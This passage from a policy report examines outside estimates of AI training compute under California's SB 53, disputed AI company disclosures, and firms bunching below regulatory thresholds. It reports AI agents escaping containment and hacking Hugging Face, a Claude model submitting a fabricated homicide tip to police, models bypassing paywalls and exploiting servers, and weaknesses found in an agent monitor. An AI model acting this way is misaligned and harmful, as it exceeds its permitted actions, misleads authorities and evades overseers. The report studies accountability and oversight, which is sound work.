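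Companies may also have unstated reasons for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose a company to lawsuits, and that copyright cases discourage disclosures about training data. Legal and commercial incentives would help explain why 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, which help sell a model, but only four published risk results at release.

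## Developers' compute figures against outside estimates

Only two of the 13 companies in the latest Transparency Index disclosed their training compute, so most public figures for the largest models are outsiders' estimates. Many come from Epoch AI. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), call Epoch's dataset of notable models the most comprehensive public one they knew of. But it had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

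### How outsiders estimate compute

Anyone can calculate a model's training compute from its active parameters and training tokens, but if the developer publishes neither figure, outsiders have to infer them. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, did this for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, as he explained in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Part of this reasoning works backward from prices. Subtracting an assumed profit margin from the price per token gives the cost of the chip time needed to process each token. That cost and an assumed utilisation give the number of operations per token, which is about twice the number of active parameters. Nesov arrived at about 650 billion active parameters and assumed 120 training tokens for each, or 7.8 × 10^13 tokens in total. Training would then take 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American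 threshold.

The hardware method, which starts from the number of chips and the length of the run, also depends on the run's numerical precision. News reports and company announcements may reveal the size of a data center, but they rarely reveal the precision. Nesov notes that most older Nvidia chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and that the newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. An outsider who guesses the precision wrong will be off by at least a factor of two, even with the right number of chips.

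Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute usually score higher. If a new model scores about as well as older ones trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, outsiders can assume that it took about the same amount. But if its developer needed only a third of the compute to get the same performance, the true figure is 10^26 FLOP. This method therefore overestimates compute most for the most efficient developers.

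### How the errors multiply

Suppose an outsider estimates from chips that a run took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The chip count and the duration could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the utilisation by a factor of 1.3. If all three errors point the same way, the combined factor is

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 2.9

The true total could then be anywhere from about 0.5 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26, on both sides of the American threshold.

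It would be bad luck for all three errors to point the same way. If they are independent, a typical combined factor is

exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)²)) ≈ 1.9

This narrows the range to between 0.8 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^26, which still includes the threshold. With the wider margin, an estimate would have to exceed about 2.9 × 10^26 before an outsider could be confident that the model was above the threshold.

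Errors in model size can distort a compute estimate even more. An outsider who assumes a fixed number of training tokens per parameter uses the parameter count twice, for the model's size and for the amount of data, so doubling the count quadruples the estimate.

Outsiders disagree about how many parameters are active in Anthropic's larger Mythos model. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses, from the memory of the chips likely to run it, that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, with roughly one in eight active on each token. Someone asks in reply why the share would be so high when Kimi K2, an open-weight model, uses about one in 30. The first ratio gives 1.25 trillion active parameters and the second about 330 billion, so with the same training data the two compute estimates would differ by a factor of almost four.

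### Counts and forecasts

Kumar and Manning report that in April 2025, Epoch AI's data included two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above the European threshold of 10^25. The first model in the dataset with an estimate above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Kumar and Manning, like Epoch AI, then forecast how many models would eventually exceed 10^26.

| Forecast | Date | Low | Middle | High |
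|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's low and high figures come from scenarios that vary investment in the largest training run, the total number of notable models each year, and the number of models close in size to the largest. Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the bounds of a 90% confidence interval.

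Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total AI compute. They assumed it would grow 4.1 times a year, an average of 3.4 from one source and 6.3 from another, with three times as much weight on the first. They call this weighting subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divided that training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI instead started with the largest training run, which it projected from investment, chip prices and the length of runs.

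The two forecasts use the same dataset, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Epoch AI's estimates for past models are too high, both forecasts probably are too. Kumar and Manning also warn that regulation could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold. If the number of such models falls short of the forecasts, possible reasons include avoidance, overestimated compute and more efficient training.

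### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that outside estimates of its models' training compute had usually been too high. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had taken far less. McCandlish acknowledged that releasing this information hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the issue had become too important to keep it secret.

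McCandlish also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN reports. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so a figure for pretraining alone could have been below the threshold even if the total was above it. The clarification does not settle whether Anthropic included teacher models and synthetic data, which SB 53 does not mention.

The statement is a self-report and doesn't identify which models "most" covers. Nesov thinks it is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, being above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. On this reading, the models below 10^26 are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0.

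That still contradicted Nesov's earlier estimate for Opus 4, so Nesov looked for assumptions that would fit.

| Assumption | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing, in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
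| Pretraining compute from the formula | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The smaller size cuts the estimate by a factor of 2.1, partly because it also reduces the amount of data. Halving the tokens per parameter then halves the estimate. The new total leaves room for about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning before the model reaches the American threshold.

Nesov chose the new assumptions to match Anthropic's statement, so the revised estimate does not confirm it. But it shows that an informed outsider can find both 3 × 10^26 and 7.3 × 10^25 plausible for the same model. California's Department of Technology has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and this evidence suggests that they often cannot.

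Anthropic's claim about "most" models is also hard to compare with Epoch AI's counts, because Anthropic was counting released models, while Epoch AI counts each pretraining run once, however many models the developer makes from it. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year, based on four pretraining runs. Two of the runs exceed 10^26 FLOP, but only three of the ten models come from them. The developer can truthfully say that most of its models were below 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI would count two of the four runs as above it.

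Company-wide spending figures do not help much either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million per run, that would pay for about 140 training runs of 10^26 operations. Anthropic could afford to cross the threshold, but the total includes research and serving customers, so it does not show how much went into any one model.

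### What a figure below 10^26 means under SB 53

Having most of its models below the threshold does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. Under the definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, training even one frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. Anthropic evidently considers itself covered, since it has published a framework to comply with the law.

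But many of the duties concern particular models, and a model below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, whoever trained it.

| Duty under SB 53 | What triggers it | Effect for a Claude model below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | The developer's status | Anthropic still needs a framework, but it only has to cover frontier models |
| Protect whistleblowers from retaliation | The developer's status | The duty remains |
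| Publish a transparency report | The release of a frontier model | No report required |
| Report critical safety incidents | An incident involving a frontier model | No report required |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | An assessment of a frontier model | No summary required |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | The developer's status and, for the most part, risks from frontier models | Unclear for a statement about this model alone |

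If Nesov's revised figure for Opus 4 is about right, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish anything when it released those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but it could shorten the next one or leave out its risk test results without breaking SB 53's rules on transparency reports.

McCandlish blames the compute threshold for excluding a serious case. OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have been enough, though, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or physically hurt.

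Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. This would also make it easier for outsiders to check whether a model is covered. With an error factor of 2.9, a model estimated at 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26. That whole range is above 10^25, so outsiders would know that the law applied without having the exact figure. The same uncertainty would then affect models near 10^25, and there may be more of those than models near 10^26. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25, about twice as many as above 10^26.

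California may also come to rely less on the threshold. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent verification at every stage of training, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The current definitions still apply.

### Efficiency and avoidance

A model's compute can fall below the threshold because its developer now trains more efficiently. Nesov guesses that methods developed in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26. A slightly larger improvement would put that model below the American threshold, even if Anthropic had not considered SB 53. McCandlish likewise attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

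A low compute figure is not evidence of avoidance. Economic theory predicts that a developer trying to escape the rules would stop just below the reporting threshold, since cutting further would weaken the model for no legal benefit. Anthropic says some of its models took far fewer than 10^26 operations, which does not fit that pattern. Its support for a lower threshold also counts against avoidance, because McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

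Neither point proves that the figures are right. A company might understate its compute to look more efficient than its competitors, even if it isn't trying to avoid the reporting threshold. Stronger evidence of avoidance would be a group of models at 9.5 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25, or an internal plan showing that the company reduced a run from 1.1 × 10^26 after its lawyers reviewed it.

### Records that would settle the disagreement

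To calculate a model's training compute, a checker would need the number of active parameters and the number of tokens in every stage of training, including those the model generated during reinforcement learning. The checker could then compare that total with a second one calculated from the hours of chip time, type of chip, precision and measured utilisation.

Nesov's revised figure of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 51 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision and the same utilisation, the same number of chip-hours would yield about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Chip-hours alone would therefore not be enough to determine which side of the American threshold the model was on.

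The records also have to show which saved copy of an earlier model each release started from. Nesov thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pretraining models they have already released. SB 53 adds the compute used in that later training to the original total.

Anthropic has all of these records, and the EU's AI Office can ask for many of them. The office would not normally publish them, so the public dispute could continue even after officials know the answer.

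In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access to its data as its own risk-assessment teams have. It also publishes a measure of how it divides its compute, but only for the company as a whole. If the evaluators' access includes training logs, they could confirm for each Claude model whether its total training compute, as counted under SB 53, exceeds 10^26 operations. Competitors would learn very little about the model's size or training data from a yes or no.

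## AI disclosures that outsiders have disputed

Outsiders could not determine how much compute Anthropic's models had used, because only Anthropic had the records. In some disputes over other disclosures, outsiders got further because they had evidence to compare with what the developer had published.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model would get a tier from one to three in every category, and the tier would determine which safeguards OpenAI had to apply.

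In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged on the basis of public evidence that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards for these models has a section on any of the four categories or mentions the tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

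That reply is partly convincing for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, so readers did learn how dangerous the company considered it. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, so readers got no substitute for the missing tier. OpenAI had recent reason to take that risk seriously. Its models hacked Hugging Face in July, an incident it revealed voluntarily, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

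Outsiders cannot tell from the system cards whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. If it did not, it broke its own framework, which the law makes binding. If it did, it may have had to publish them. The Midas Project says OpenAI had committed to publishing its risk assessments, and SB 53 separately requires a summary of such assessments for each new frontier model. But OpenAI does not have to disclose the three models' compute, so outsiders cannot confirm that the SB 53 requirement applied.

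Fortune (2026) reported that the group had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. As of mid-September, the newer allegation had been denied but not ruled on, and a fine was possible.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that covered, among other things, the danger of AI automating AI research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software, and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

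METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

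The public sentence accurately summarised Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR's complaint is therefore about favourable framing, or at most an omission, and METR could make it only because it had both versions.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated research, which the company had revised since its previous report in February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of METR's work and Anthropic's policy (quoted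 in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR based its review on unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees worked inside the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

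From this, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
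| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Inside access changed the result; Mowshowitz notes that the index had pointed to about 1.7 before the newest internal models were included. Inside access also helped METR discount weaker evidence. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight because someone who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the results.

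Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the pace as about twice that of "a year ago", which is not METR's baseline, and its summary did not mention that the comparison covered only well-specified tasks.

METR's figure of two does not by itself prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because Anthropic was estimating how much AI sped up its research, while METR estimated the total speed-up from all causes, three months later. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), which is still below two. The true effect may be larger, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. The difference between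 Anthropic's own two texts is better evidence that it understated the acceleration.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check most of METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but it could not describe all of the missing evidence. It wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

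Anthropic also controlled part of what METR saw. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Most of these pressures would push an evaluator toward leniency, which makes METR's criticism somewhat more credible.

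Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from which Anthropic redacted nothing. The review was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked only for minor changes. The absence of redactions is not evidence of greater openness, because when evaluators see less of a company's confidential material, there is less to redact.

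In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) found a plainer error in Anthropic's February report. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate. METR also published a second review that anticipated the changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public version.

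Anthropic hasn't contested METR's November findings. Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company "broadly" agreed with METR but would not provide the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She called the difficulty of verifying the report a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

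Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic's stated concern about competitors is much weaker for a confidential copy, although every additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

### The false police tip

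On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was "generating and performing example tasks" on random web pages when it reached a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

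The Philadelphia Police Department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but nobody disputed the facts in this disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its account | 83 |

The discovery date comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had a copy of the tip all along, but the notification email had gone to spam, and nothing indicated that an AI model had written the tip. They therefore had little chance of discovering the incident themselves, though they could confirm it once they knew about it.

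Most of the delay came in the 72 days before Anthropic knew of the incident, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that kind of delay. California's SB 53 would not have required a report, since nobody was killed or physically hurt. If it had, its 15-day deadline would have been October 13, so a report to the state on October 9 would have been on time. Under the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027, the same report would have been more than a week late.

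Anthropic described cases in which Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. The company searched its own logs and decided what counted as unintended. An outsider can confirm a listed action by asking the website's owner, but cannot tell what the search missed. Anthropic effectively conceded that its monitoring had been inadequate when it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that the monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

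### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard. LMArena users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and these votes determine each model's score, much as game results determine a chess player's rating. The score of 1417 put Maverick in second place.

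The version that people could download differed from the one tested. Meta had disclosed this in a sense, by using the word "experimental" and noting on a chart that it had optimized the tested version for conversation. But a reader who saw the score next to the new model's name would naturally have attributed the score to that model.

Within days, users noticed that the leaderboard version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable version wrote much plainer ones. Outsiders could put the same question to both, which is rarely possible in disputes about AI disclosures.

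Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions and that this one was optimized for chat. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so that people could read the answers, and it updated its policies to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluation. It also added the downloadable version, which initially ranked 32nd.

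The score was real but, as in Anthropic's case, the alleged failure was favourable framing, because the score was attached to a product it did not describe.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, and nobody could have detected this from the published score. If chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the best of 27 equal versions will score about 20 points above their true level.

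### How the problems came to light

| Case | Who noticed, and how | Time until the public knew | What outsiders still cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk tiers | A watchdog group read public documents | About three months after the first release | Whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately |
| Anthropic's acceleration | METR compared the private and public reports | 12 weeks after the report | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
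| The police tip | Anthropic searched its logs | 12 weeks after the tip | Whether the search missed other actions |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Users compared two versions | Days after the announcement | How Meta chose the version it submitted |

Reading public documents takes few resources, and the company cannot prevent it. But this kind of check works only where the company has promised something specific enough for a reader to notice that it is missing. If OpenAI had promised in its framework only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had little basis for its objection.

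Users were the fastest to dispute disclosures, but they can test only what a company lets them use. They could not have found out how quickly Anthropic's research was moving or whether OpenAI had assessed a model for loss of control.

Evaluators with inside access can find problems that never reach customers. During a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Evaluators need a developer's permission for this access, so the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to be examined this way.

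A company reviewing its own records can search places that nobody else would think to look, but it also decides how hard to look. Anthropic's August report contained another such admission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons. Readers of Anthropic's earlier descriptions of those safeguards could not have known about the gap.

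### Why the cases cannot give a rate of misreporting

Two of the four cases involve Anthropic, but that does not mean Anthropic is less accurate than its competitors. Both disputes arose only because Anthropic let METR compare a private report with the public one and published the results of its own log search.

Suppose that Norvale and a more secretive competitor each publish 200 statements, 10 of which are misleading. Outsiders can check half of Norvale's statements but only one in 20 of the competitor's. If they recognize every misleading statement they check, they will find about five from Norvale and probably no more than one from the competitor. Norvale will look far worse, although both companies published the same number of misleading statements.

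The number of known cases is also a poor guide to the total. Four known cases would imply about eight in total if outsiders discover half of cases, and 200 if they discover 2%. Nobody knows what share outsiders discover, and it surely differs between a leaderboard score that thousands of people can test and an incident recorded only in a company's logs.

The number of known cases depends on what counts as one. These four disputes include no proven false statements, but counting every alleged failure could give six: three releases without risk tiers, one understated acceleration, one late disclosure and one leaderboard score. Journalists and watchdog groups also look for striking failures, so thousands of routine statements that are probably accurate never enter the record.

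Estimating how often a company's statements are misleading would require checking a random sample of them against the company's records. If 3 out of 100 were misleading, the true rate would probably be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. METR had the kind of access needed for such a check, but used it to examine a single question, which it chose for its importance.

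## How firms in other industries report near regulatory thresholds

Nobody has checked a random sample of AI developers' statements against their records. Researchers have come closer to doing this with employers, listed companies and factories, because thousands of these firms report on themselves and for some there is a second set of records to compare with the reports.

### Measuring a crowd below a threshold

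Economists look for *bunching*, an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold. They count the firms in narrow size bands and fit a smooth curve to the counts far from the threshold. The curve predicts how many firms would be near the threshold if there were no threshold. If the actual count just below it is higher than predicted, some firms have probably moved there from above, which should also leave fewer firms than predicted just above it.

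*Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (Dharmapala, 2016) applied this method to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires companies to have controls over their financial reporting and to have an outside auditor attest to those controls. Companies are exempt from the auditor requirement if their *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is below $75 million.

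Dharmapala collected about 161,000 yearly figures from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and sorted them into bands $1 million wide. The curve, which left out everything between $66 million and $83 million, predicted 1,334 figures between $66 million and $75 million in the years after the law. There were 257 more than that. To convert this excess into dollars, divide it by the number of figures expected in each of the nine bands:

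257 ÷ (1,334 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.7

The excess equals the number of figures normally found in 1.7 bands of $1 million each, so companies near the threshold reduced their float by about $1.7 million on average. Dharmapala estimates that the auditor requirement would have cost each of them a net $4 million to $6 million over the years they expected to avoid it.

Firms did not cluster at $75 million before the law, so the later clustering is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence is weaker in one respect, because the shortfall of firms above the threshold was much smaller than the excess below it. The two matched better when Dharmapala estimated the expected distribution from the years before the law.

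Most of the companies clustered below the threshold had floats between $69 million and $71 million, rather than right at the threshold. Companies cannot fully control their share price on the day that determines their float, so cautious companies leave a margin.

Bunching measures the net effect of a rule. If the audits had increased investors' trust enough to outweigh the cost, companies would have bunched just above $75 million instead of just below it.

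### How companies stayed under $75 million

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, a draft of an article published the next year, studied what companies did to stay exempt from Section 404. They compared exempt companies with small companies that the rule already covered, which made a useful control group because they had little reason to shrink below $75 million. For most of the period, covered companies could become exempt only if both their revenue and their float stayed below $25 million for two years.

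The two groups could have differed before the law, so Gao and colleagues also measured the difference for 1999 to 2001 and subtracted it. After the law, the exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to the control group, to be under $75 million a year later.

Some companies near the threshold did stay smaller by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares that outsiders held. But they also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter ending on the date their float was measured. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, by Nondorf, Singer and You, likewise found that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value in that quarter. A threshold can therefore distort what a company tells both its investors and the regulator.

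The American AI laws also measure revenue over a fixed period, the previous calendar year. A developer with $495 million in revenue by mid-December could postpone a $10 million sale until January and remain below the $500 million threshold for another year.

Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies on either side of the $75 million float threshold and found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but reduced the market value of small companies. According to Dharmapala, Iliev noticed some apparent bunching in the sample of 301 companies. Because companies could have manipulated their 2004 float, Iliev used their float from 2002, before they had any reason to manipulate it, to predict which side of the threshold they would be on.

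Comparisons of AI developers above and below a threshold have the same problem. If the developers with the most to hide arrange to stay below it, those above will look more honest even if the law hasn't made anyone more honest.

### French firms with 49 employees

Unlike the evidence above, research on French employers can distinguish firms that stay small from firms that only report fewer staff than they have, because the same firms reported their staff numbers to two different authorities.

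A French firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body representing staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other things. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax returns from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year, and focused on manufacturers.

Firm sizes usually follow a *power law*, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β. Garicano and colleagues estimated β at about 1.8, so there should be only about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. But the tax returns showed a sharp drop at 50. Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. Among firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

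Garicano and colleagues calculated from the shape of the distribution that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

These estimates assume that firms really stayed small. Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting could explain much of the pattern, since employers who lied risked fines and prison, France had 2,190 inspectors, and workers are hard to hide. They also checked whether owners were splitting firms into subsidiaries. The drop at 50 employees appeared among stand-alone firms too, so splitting could not fully explain it.

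An employer could appear smaller by writing a lower number of workers on the tax form, without hiding any of them. According to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), this number normally had no effect on a firm's taxes, so tax officials did not check it and a wrong answer did not lead to a fine. The same employers also had to declare each worker individually to the social security system, which used the information to calculate pensions and other benefits, and mistakes in those declarations could lead to heavy fines.

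Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's size from social security records for 2002 to 2015, using the definition on the tax form, and the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared.

Many of the differences between the two figures were probably honest mistakes, since only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the recalculated number even at sizes where they had no regulatory reason to lie. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the declared number to 49 each time. Honest mistakes would not produce this pattern, which was still visible at firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

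The declared number also predicted whether firms complied with the rules better than the true one did.

| What happens at 50 employees | By the number the firm declared | By social security records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Drops sharply | No visible drop |
| Share of firms with a works council | Jumps from about 25% to 60% | Almost no jump |
| Share of firms that pay out profit shares | Jumps | No jump |

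This is odd because the law based these duties on a different count, which converted part-time workers into full-time equivalents, and the duties applied only after a firm had exceeded the threshold for a number of months. Calculating that count required details of every contract, which employees and unions did not have. The declared number was often the only public one, and *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people inside and outside the firm therefore used it instead.

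They also found that firms that under-reported later grew about as much as comparable firms that did not. If most of the firms clustered at 49 had under-reported, the 3.4% figure is probably too high, because it assumes that firms held back their growth or paid for duties that many of them ignored.

The dispute is not completely settled. Garicano and colleagues also found a drop at 50 workers in social security data, though a less clear one. They found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, which they took to mean that firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting could produce the same result. If a firm with 55 workers declares 49, its investment per worker looks 12% higher than it is. The recalculated sizes are better evidence because they allow a comparison between two measures of the same firm's size.

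### Toxic releases and unmonitored days

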